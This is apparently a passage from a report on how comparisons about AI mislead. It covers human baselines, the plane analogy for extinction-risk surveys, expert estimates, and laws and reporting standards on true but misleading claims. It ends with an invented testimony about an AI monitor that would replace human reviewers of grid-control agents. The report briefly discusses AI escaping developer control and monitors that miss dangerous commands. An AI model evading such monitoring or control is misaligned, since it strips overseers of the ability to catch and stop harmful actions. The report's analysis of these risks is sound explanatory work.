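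Experiments on a related question suggest why comparing a model to a human misleads. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. People therefore conclude too much from an AI's success on a hard task or its failure on an easy one. For example, a person who passes a bar exam can also read a letter and follow instructions, so people assume a model that passes can too, although nobody has tested those abilities.

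Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people use a model's answers to some questions to predict how it will do on others. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because success in one area had led people to trust the models in others where they were unreliable. The models are now old, and the participants saw individual answers rather than job titles or percentiles. But a phrase such as "PhD-level" encourages the same generalisation without showing the reader any of the model's answers.

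### A week's work, restated

The headline of Faisal's article on the November update begins "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work" and goes on to warn that AI still fails at judgement. The warning is useful, but 27 hours is only about three and a half working days, and "can finish" conceals the 50%. A fairer account would be:

> In November 2026, the best public AI models succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person new to the project about 27 hours, or three to four working days. Most of the human times are estimates. The tasks had clear instructions and checkable results. The models succeed more often at shorter tasks, and they still do worse than people at some work that needs judgement. The tests did not measure whether it is safe to leave a model unsupervised.

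A headline writer could use "AI succeeds half the time at three-day software tasks", which is short and accurate enough. "Three days or more" would be wrong, because AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer.

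## Comparing an estimated chance of catastrophe with a familiar danger

Comparing "a 10% chance of extinction" from AI with a familiar danger, such as a plane crash, can hide how differently the two numbers are produced. A crash rate comes from counting crashes, just as an AI model's success rate comes from counting its successes on hundreds of tasks. Nobody can count how often AI causes human extinction, so the 10% must be estimated some other way.

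### Counting and judging

A frequency, such as Waymo's rate of injury crashes, comes from counting cases, and anyone with the records can check it. A judged probability is how strongly a person believes something will happen. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should be as willing to bet on it as on drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 1,000 events and about 100 of them happen, listeners have good reason to take their next 10% estimate seriously. Nobody can have such a record for human extinction. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most journalists and other non-technical people assume a figure from a senior AI researcher is an expert estimate, even though no established field has a record of predicting extinction. The lack of past cases isn't reassuring, though, because the AI systems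 that people worry about most don't exist yet.

Turning a percentage into a count makes an error rate clearer but works badly for an estimated chance of catastrophe. "10 in 100" suggests that someone has examined 100 cases, but the estimate is about a single future.

### Where the plane comparison came from

In early 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of a US campaign group, gave a talk about AI to heads of institutions and media organisations. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, they asked the audience to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who made it say there is a 10% chance that "everybody goes down". Raskin repeated the comparison in a television interview, transcribed in *Video Link*, and the presenter, Lester Holt, replied "Leave me at the gate!" Raskin had answered "I don't know!" moments earlier when Holt asked for his own view of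 the risk.

The Center for Humane Technology's summary of its talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), states the underlying claim that "half of AI researchers" believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences and received 738 responses (17%). It asked respondents for their "current best guesses".

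The claim matches a question that 162 of them answered about the probability that human inability to control future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10%. Another 149 people estimated the probability that AI advances would cause the same outcome for any reason, and their median was 5%. One person could not consistently give both answers, because losing control is only one of the possible reasons. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific scenario may seem likelier than a general one.

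The talk changed "half of those who answered" to "half of AI researchers" and left out disempowerment, which people could survive. Some critics make the opposite mistake and object that only 162 of 4,271 people answered the question. AI Impacts chose at random which respondents saw it, so the small sample makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. The 95% uncertainty interval around "half" is about 42% to 58%.

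A more serious worry is that people who fear AI may have been more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the questions' framing. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitations didn't mention risk. In the following year's survey, the median answer among people who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI was 5%, the same as for everyone else. This is good evidence that a few worried enthusiasts didn't produce the result, although it can't rule out smaller biases.

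### What later surveys found

In 2023 the group invited about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to four versions of the question:

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" long-run effects, assuming that machines can one day do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
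| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The last column shows that answers to the second and third questions barely differ, though the medians make the third look twice as alarming. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. Only one of the four wordings led at least half of respondents to answer that high, so a speaker who wants to say "half of AI researchers" has to pick that one.

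Researchers also disagree far more than a median suggests. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave them no chance. A median of 5% does not mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster, a misreading that AI Impacts corrects in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*.

The answers to the 2023 survey predate most of the progress described in this report, but a reader could easily mistake them for recent opinion because the journal version came out in October 2025.

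### Would you board?

The plane comparison accurately conveys the stakes. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison also correctly shows that someone else is taking the risk on the public's behalf. Harris and Raskin complained that companies were "rapidly onboarding people onto this plane", and most of those people have never agreed to board.

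An airline would soon discover a 10% risk of crashing from its flight record, without needing its engineers' opinions. A plane with that risk on every flight would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving 50 flights. AI researchers have no comparable record from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe.

The engineers in the comparison are judging a plane they built, which is about to take off. The survey's respondents had published on many kinds of AI, and they were judging systems that nobody had designed. Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A closer comparison would be asking people who work on today's aircraft how safe some future kind of aircraft would be.

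The two risks also cover different periods. A flight lasts hours, whereas three of the four survey questions had no deadline and the other covered a century. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over 100 years, it would be about 0.1% a year. That would still be an enormous risk of extinction, but it calls for a different response from a 10% risk within hours.

Finally, Holt could stay at the gate and lose only a trip. No individual can opt out of an AI catastrophe, and a government that stopped AI would give up its benefits and still have to worry about AI development in other countries. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. AI could also be compared to an operation with the same 10% chance of killing the patient, which many people would accept if their illness was likely to kill them anyway. We therefore can't decide whether to accept a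 risk from its probability alone.

A defender of the comparison could reply that the lack of test flights makes matters worse, since nobody should board an untested plane whose makers can't agree on whether it will crash. This is a good argument for demanding evidence of safety before companies build more powerful systems. But it depends on how little is known about the risk, so it would be almost as strong if the engineers had estimated a 2% chance of a crash.

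AI Impacts argues more modestly that the guesses are worth reporting because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because every AI policy depends on somebody's guess about the future, stated or not. The group recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful analysis. This justifies quoting the survey, but not comparing its respondents to engineers who have inspected a plane.

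It is also unclear whether such warnings move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers didn't test the plane comparison.

A fairer statement of the survey result would be:

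In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. They gave personal guesses about systems that nobody had built. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median was 5% for most wordings.

### Calculators, lightning and "low" risks

Reassuring comparisons need the same checks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has parodied the argument that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. The comparison does show that outperforming people at one task isn't dangerous in itself, but a calculator can't make plans or act on them, and those are the abilities that cause concern.

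Humanity has survived every earlier technology, as people point out, but this record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Any living observer would see an unbroken run of survivals, whether the past risks were tiny or substantial, because a technology that killed everyone would have left nobody to describe it.

Comparing the chance of catastrophe with a small, familiar risk may even change the estimate. The *FAQ* describes a study by Karger and colleagues in which some people read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

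Both the examples and the format changed, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, that the lower answers may be no more accurate, and that people who have thought hard about AI give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who haven't. These replies are reasonable, but if mentioning lightning can move an estimate this far, people probably don't hold such estimates very firmly.

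Speakers can avoid false precision by using words instead of numbers, but then listeners have to guess which number is meant. Even surveys from the same group define their words differently. In 2022, a question about rapid AI progress labelled 0–20% "quite unlikely" and 21–40% "unlikely". In 2023, a question about whether AI could explain its decisions used "very unlikely" for under 10% and "unlikely" for 10–40%. A 15% chance is therefore "quite unlikely" on the 2022 scale and "unlikely" on the 2023 scale.

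On the 2023 scale, a 5% chance of human extinction is "very unlikely". That label is fair for a 5% chance of rain but badly misleading for extinction, because most listeners would take it to mean that they could forget about the risk. If a company calls a catastrophic risk "very low", it should give a range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year", and explain how it arrived at that range. If it can't give a range, it should say so, because "very low" sounds like the result of an assessment.

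### Should people stop using analogies for AI?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett would stop relying on most analogies for AI risk, mainly because he thinks people choose them to suit their conclusions. For example, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has mentioned a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but can maul its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison shouldn't be to a golden retriever instead. In his view, the chimpanzee comparison can show that an AI might turn out badly despite careful training, but it provides no evidence that this is likely.

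Barnett accepts analogies that explain a new idea or describe how someone sees a problem. He also accepts using past cases as a base rate, but only if the speaker looks for all the relevant cases, not just the frightening ones. Otherwise, he wants people to argue from the details of how AI systems work.

One reply is that nobody has a detailed theory of future AI either. Barnett himself expects AI systems to fit into society much as current trends suggest, and a critic objected that calling this a "straightforward extrapolation" is also an appeal to intuition. Others argued that most people need something concrete, and suggested offering two rival analogies and explaining which is closer. This would work well for the plane comparison, because listeners who heard about both the flight and the operation would find it much harder to treat either one as proof.

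*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* makes a similar case about comparing AI with dangerous germs. Germs attack bodies, which change little and which scientists have long studied, whereas AI could do harm through computer networks, the economy or politics. Countries have also spent decades building disease reporting, laboratory rules and a ban on biological weapons, but according to the essay, little comparable exists for AI. The comparison could therefore falsely reassure people that familiar controls will work.

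Commenters questioned how well anyone understands the immune system, so a comparator may be less familiar than it seems. Another replied that whether a comparison is good depends on the speaker's point. The essayist partly agreed, accepting "Covid-19 showed that fast-growing problems need early action" but rejecting "AI needs the same regulation as germs". The second claim holds only if the two dangers are alike in many more ways. By this test, the plane comparison can support "a 10% chance of death is a lot", but not "the experts have examined AI and found this risk".

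### Reporting what Hubinger and Christiano said

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, backed a colleague who had resigned in alarm. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that might soon improve itself, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays BBC reporting.

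The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combines two separate statements by the researcher. He said that AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance that it will at more than 10%. "A 10% chance that it could" may suggest that there is a 90% chance that it can't.

Axios compared the warning to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is better than the 2023 version because it concerns a future machine and the speaker works on safety. But it still suggests immediate danger by putting the listener on a plane about to take off, whereas Hubinger had called the risk from today's models low.

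News reports often list such estimates together, although they describe different events. Axios supplied the second and third rows of this table, and Grace and colleagues the last three:

| Whose estimate | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | Not stated |
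| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years |
| AI experts in the Karger study, 2022 (median) | 3% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 |

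Amodei's estimate includes very bad outcomes that don't kill everyone, so he may be no more pessimistic than Hubinger. Hubinger's figure is about twice the researchers' 5%, but it covers a decade rather than a century. If the researchers' risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 0.5% per decade, a twentieth of Hubinger's.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, "most people could die". He gave no probability. A headline such as "OpenAI director expects AI to kill most people" would drop both conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of building it that way is 30%, the chance of then losing control is 70%, and the chance that most people then die is 50%. The overall chance would be 10.5%, but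 if the first figure were 5%, it would be under 2%. Christiano's statement is compatible with either, so a reporter shouldn't turn it into a percentage.

A fair report of Hubinger's estimate could read:

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. This is his personal judgement, not a rate calculated from past cases. He considers the risk from today's models low but fears that AI may soon begin to improve itself. He also says Anthropic has no plan yet for making far more capable systems safe. Other people give much lower or higher estimates.

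The statement about the missing plan deserves as much space as the 10%. Hubinger is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and a legislator can ask the company to produce one. If readers need help picturing 10%, it is slightly less than the chance of rolling a total of five with two dice. The writer should still call Hubinger's figure a judgement, because the comparison could make it seem as exact as the odds for dice.

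## Legal and reporting rules that apply to these claims

Most of the misleading comparisons described so far contain no false number, so a rule against false statements would not cover them. Some laws also forbid true statements that mislead. In the United States these laws mainly protect customers and investors, so a company faces less legal risk when it misleads legislators with a true statement.

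### Testimony to Congress

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified under oath in 1966 about his company's bankruptcy. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and he replied that the company had held one in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and a jury convicted him of perjury.

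In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a perjury conviction under section 1621 of the federal criminal code, which punishes a witness for stating under oath something "which he does not believe to be true". Bronston believed what he said, and the statute does not mention true statements that imply something false. In the Court's view, a lawyer who gets an evasive answer should notice and ask again. Section 1621 also applies to sworn testimony before Congress, so a witness does not commit perjury by offering a misleading comparison if every statement in it is true.

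The *Bronston* ruling offers witnesses only limited protection for misleading numbers. The trial judge had given the example of someone who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, said five. The Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even "technically true", because the truth of an answer depends on the question. A sworn witness who is asked how many crashes a fleet has had and knowingly gives only the number of serious ones, without saying so, could therefore be committing perjury. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey answered a question about worst-case delays with medians, but the letter was unsworn and it labelled the figures as medians. *Bronston* leaves it to the questioner to ask a follow-up question after that kind of answer.

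The Court's reasoning suits live questioning better than prepared testimony. It noted that the law of fraud is stricter, partly because fraudsters choose and arrange their own statements, whereas lawyers largely control what a witness discloses. A company that writes its own testimony also chooses and arranges its statements, and a senator with five minutes for questions may never ask about the comparison. However, the wording of the perjury statute is the same for live answers and prepared testimony.

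The Supreme Court made a similar distinction for statements about loans in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, he was billed $269,000, including interest. He disputed the bill, telling contractors for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency collecting the debt, that he had borrowed $110,000. Lower courts upheld his conviction under section 1014, which forbids false statements meant to influence the FDIC's decisions on loans, because his words were at least misleading.

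The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a misleading statement was not enough, since it can be true and section 1014 mentions only false statements. One example from the argument was a surgeon who misleads a new patient by truthfully claiming to have performed an operation a hundred times, without mentioning that 99 of those patients died.

The Court sent Thompson's case back for the lower court to decide whether a jury could find his statements false in context. In a separate opinion, Justice Alito imagined a girl who has eaten all 12 cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, says "I ate three." Her answer is literally true, but in context it means she ate only three, which is false. Alito saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and those that merely mislead, so relying on literal truth is risky.

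Section 1001 is the more relevant statute for testimony to Congress. *Thompson* does not govern such testimony, because section 1014 concerns dealings with financial institutions. Neither case interpreted section 1001, which applies even without an oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), it forbids knowingly and wilfully making a materially "false, fictitious, or fraudulent" statement in a congressional investigation or review. Like section 1014, it does not use the word "misleading", so courts may well read it just as narrowly, though the word "fraudulent" could let prosecutors charge a wider range of statements.

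Section 1001 also forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but only if the speaker had a legal duty to disclose that fact. The investigation or review must have the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress, so it is unclear whether the section covers a company's reply to a single senator's letter, such as Markey's.

Obstruction law covers misleading statements. Section 1505 of the U.S. Code (2011) makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry by either House or one of its committees. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Processes* explains that an appeals court reversed the convictions of John Poindexter, a former national security adviser who had testified falsely to Congress, because it found "corruptly" too vague. Congress responded in 1996 by defining the word as acting with an improper purpose, "including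 making a false or misleading statement".

A true comparison could therefore be a crime if the speaker used it to obstruct a committee's inquiry. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, so an engineer who sincerely offers a poor comparison at a hearing breaks none of these laws. The European Union's AI Act is stricter about information that authorities request, and lets them fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies.

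### What customers will understand

Under advertising law, whether a claim is deceptive depends on how customers understand it. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* defines a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their decisions. The FTC (2016) judges an advertisement by its "net impression", and a company must make any necessary qualification prominent enough to correct a misleading impression. Placing words and pictures together can amount to a claim, and so can leaving out a fact that readers need. Truth in Advertising's *Truth Is Not Always a Defense* quotes a court that described this approach as looking at the "entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

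This test is almost the same as the definition of a misleading comparison, and the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. The EU's law on unfair commercial practices is even more explicit, banning presentations likely to deceive the average consumer "even if the information is factually correct". Because both laws are about selling things, they would not normally apply to a company's testimony to legislators, but they would apply if the company put the same comparison in an advertisement.

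The FTC acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was over 98% accurate on all kinds of text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), tests found the tool about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-generated text. According to the FTC's complaint, students in Norway had built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and made it freely available. They had trained it on academic writing, but Workado's customers were using it on marketing copy.

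The FTC also describes the 53% figure inconsistently. Its analysis calls it accuracy on AI-generated text, which would mean that the tool missed nearly half of such text. Its announcement calls it accuracy on "general-purpose content", which many readers will take to include human writing. Neither document gives the share of human writing that the tool wrongly flagged, which an honest writer accused of using AI would want to know.

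The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. The final order, which the FTC's commissioners approved 3–0, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless the claims are not misleading and it already has competent and reliable evidence for them. The proposed order also required Workado to describe that evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. Requiring evidence is a powerful rule for technical comparisons because a regulator can enforce it without first proving that a number is wrong.

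Texas used its consumer law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is something an AI system has made up. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain what any such measure means and how it was calculated.

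A hospital would need both explanations because the advertised figure does not show what counts as severe, or whether the rate is per summary, per patient or per sentence. If it is per summary, the rule of three implies that Pieces would need about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe hallucinations to support the claim with 95% confidence.

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for systems that a driver must supervise. State law forbids carmakers to make untrue or misleading statements in advertising. The administrative judge found "Full Self-Driving Capability" plainly false and "Autopilot" misleading because it was ambiguous. The ambiguity let Tesla deny that it had promised a car that drives itself. A law against only false statements might not have covered "Autopilot". The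 department also argued that Tesla's instructions to stay attentive could not make up for names that contradicted them.

The department adopted the judge's main findings in December 2025 and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. In February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licence. Tesla, which had kept using the name for more than three years after the accusation, sued to overturn the finding.

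### Laws written for AI and automated vehicles

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

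Suppose a large developer announces that its model failed a virology test, but omits that the model's safeguards made it refuse most of the questions. Readers would conclude that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, and the announcement could break the law even though the score is correct. A developer that makes an honest mistake is protected only if the mistake was also reasonable, which should discourage companies from calling a risk "very low" without assessing it.

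The law covers only a small part of what companies say about AI. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as the model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Calling a model "PhD-level" is not usually a statement about catastrophic risk, so buyers misled by that phrase would have to rely on consumer law.

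New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version forbade large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the safety documents it required. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. The first is using restricted terms for a vehicle that the government has not authorised as self-driving. Ministers consulted in 2025 on which terms to restrict. The second offence is marketing a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which a company could do without saying anything false. The government has said it aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

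Neither offence is about how safe a vehicle is. Tesla's claim of a "seven-fold improvement" with its driver-assistance system, for example, would be an offence only if it led people to think the car could drive itself. A misleading crash rate falls under general consumer law.

### Half-truths told to investors

US securities law forbids half-truths, meaning true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In *Thompson*, the Supreme Court cited the Securities Act of 1933 as an example of a law that expressly covers such omissions. But investors usually have no claim if a company says nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to his telling them that he had dessert.

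A robotaxi company might face a lawsuit if it told investors about 95% fewer serious crashes without mentioning that it had counted only three, and if the omission mattered to their decisions. Investors who sue under the main anti-fraud rule must also show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. A company that published no crash rate would face less legal risk.

### Reporting standards

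Reporting standards can call for information that the law allows a company to withhold. McCaslin and colleagues developed one such standard, STREAM, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities after consulting 23 experts. Under STREAM, a company that uses a human baseline should describe who took part, how it recruited them, how well they did, and how it got them to perform at their best. It should also describe any differences between the participants' test and the model's. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

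STREAM's requirements on interpretation go further than most. A company should connect its conclusions about a model's abilities or risks to the evidence, state what evidence would have disproved them, and disclose whether it committed to that test in advance. The claim that a model is "PhD-level" would be much better if every company making it had to name a result that would disprove it. Under STREAM, a company should also report any notable disagreement about what the results mean and how much time it allowed for interpreting them before release.

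Some details could help people who want to make weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing those details only to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

STREAM sets standards for the report, not the test. A company could satisfy it by honestly describing a weak human baseline and still advertise the result as "beats experts".

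Scores for the same model are often scattered across company blogs, papers and rankings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers them into one record and shows whether the settings needed to repeat a test are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether it is comparable with others. For example, the system traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of the benchmark.

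The system covers about 100,000 results, and most are hard to check. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Only one party reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers had nothing to compare them with. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

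The cards can show that two accurate scores came from different conditions. But nobody has to fill in the missing fields, and the cards don't cover whether a phrase such as "better than a lawyer" follows from a score.

Under the UK's Code of Practice for Statistics, government statisticians should explain the strengths and limits of their figures, describe the uncertainty, and provide comparisons that help people interpret them. The Office for Statistics Regulation also expects ministers to use figures responsibly, which is why it ruled on Rishi Sunak's claims about debt and asylum. AI companies can adopt the code voluntarily, but it does not bind them.

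US federal agencies must follow guidelines under the Information Quality Act of 2000 for presenting information accurately, clearly and completely, and for letting affected people request corrections. Despite these guidelines, NHTSA told the public for years that human error caused 94% of serious crashes.

### Who checks, and what no rule covers

| Rule | Does it reach true but misleading statements? | Who enforces it |
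|---|---|---|
| Perjury (section 1621) | No | Federal prosecutors |
| False statements (section 1001) | Probably not, unless the speaker conceals something they had a duty to disclose | Federal prosecutors |
| Obstructing Congress (section 1505) | Yes, if the purpose was improper | Federal prosecutors |
| US consumer law | Yes, in marketing | The FTC and state attorneys general |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, about catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and in good faith | California's attorney general |
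| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, about whether a vehicle can drive itself | British authorities, once the offences are in force |
| US securities law | Yes, if the omission matters to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission, prosecutors and investors |
| UK statistics code | Yes | The Office for Statistics Regulation, which can criticise but not fine |
| STREAM and Evaluation Cards | They ask for details that would help expose them | Nobody, because both are voluntary |

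Even a binding rule is hard to enforce if only the company has the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on publicly available information and products. When a company gives outsiders more access, it can influence what they examine and publish.

Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits with four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and only the highest could rule out serious deception by the audited company. They also warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within weeks as systems change, so each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds. A comparison based on last year's model should also state those conditions.

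Audits would help with the claims companies make, but much of the trouble comes from what they leave out. A company can generally withhold a figure legally, such as how often its vehicles need remote help, unless a specific rule or a subpoena requires it. Legislators who want that figure would do better to require companies to disclose it than to ban misleading substitutes.

Most of these laws also apply only to people selling something. The campaign group that called Waymo 5.5 times worse than a human driver was not advertising a product, and neither is a journalist who reports a conditional warning as a forecast. US law broadly protects such speakers even when they are wrong, so the usual remedy is for someone else to publish a correction.

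These rules also don't clearly cover a comparison that misleads only about what is acceptable. When the hospital's spokesman says that nobody who plays football has grounds to object to the dosing software, both risk figures are correct and he implies nothing false about either risk. His argument is bad, but the hospital's patients and managers have to recognize that themselves.

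## Writing and checking a comparison, step by step

Few binding rules cover comparisons that are true but misleading, so avoiding and catching these comparisons is mostly left to the people who write them and the people who question them. The nine steps below are for both groups.

Some of the steps come from research on evidence communication, which aims to inform people's decisions without steering them. Blastland and colleagues published five rules for it in 2020. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) summarises them: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people about likely misunderstandings. Other steps come from research on risk communication, especially by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. The rest are proposals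 based on the cases in earlier sections, and nobody has tested the nine steps as a whole.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision the listener faces | Risk communication research |
| 2. State the quantity in full | The rules on uncertainty and evidence quality |
| 3. Name the conclusion the comparison should support | Proposed here |
| 4. Match the comparator on unit, population and conditions | Proposed here, drawing on regulators' rulings and reporting standards |
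| 5. Try a comparator that points the other way | Proposed here |
| 6. Keep the plain number beside the comparison | Limited support from one experiment |
| 7. Say what the comparison does not show | The rule on misunderstandings |
| 8. Ask listeners what they conclude | Risk communication research |
| 9. Correct the comparison publicly if it fails | Proposed here, with some support from the Covid-19 pandemic |

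### An invented testimony

Suppose AI agents operate the switches on a power grid, and the law requires a human reviewer to approve each command before it takes effect. A legislative committee is considering a bill that would let power companies replace the reviewers with an AI monitor, a program that watches the agents and raises an alert when a command looks dangerous. A firm that sells such a monitor testifies. The firm, its words and all its figures are invented:

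> Our monitor reacts faster than a smoke alarm. It makes fewer errors than human reviewers, and it outscored 90% of safety engineers.

The firm has evidence for each claim:

- The monitor typically raises an alert 2 seconds after a command takes effect, though the slowest 1% of alerts take more than 40 seconds. A household smoke alarm took 30 seconds to sound in the firm's test.
- The firm gave the monitor and a team of reviewers the same 10,000 past commands. The monitor made 50 errors and the reviewers made 200.
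- The monitor and 40 safety engineers took a written test about industrial accidents. The monitor outscored 36 of them.

### Start from the decision

The committee has to decide whether the monitor can safely replace the reviewers. A witness who writes this down first can see which facts matter. In *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Fischhoff proposes including any fact that might change the choices of a significant share of the audience. His example is surgery on an artery in the neck to reduce the risk of a stroke. One analysis estimated that 15% of patients should decline the operation if they learned of the risk of death, 5% if they learned of the risk of a stroke, and 3% if they learned of the risk of facial paralysis. Each of the other seven risks, such as headaches and broken teeth, would change the decision for about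 1% of patients or fewer. A doctor shouldn't hide those risks but should make sure patients understand the first three.

The testimony does not include the facts that matter most to the committee, which are how many dangerous commands would get through and whether the monitor can stop them in time.

Experts often guess wrongly about what their audience wants to know. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) describes a study of why Kenyan farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses that could have reduced food poisoning. The experts had not realised that shoppers were afraid of the disinfectant. A witness can avoid some of these mistakes by asking the committee's staff what its members are unsure about.

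### State the quantity in full

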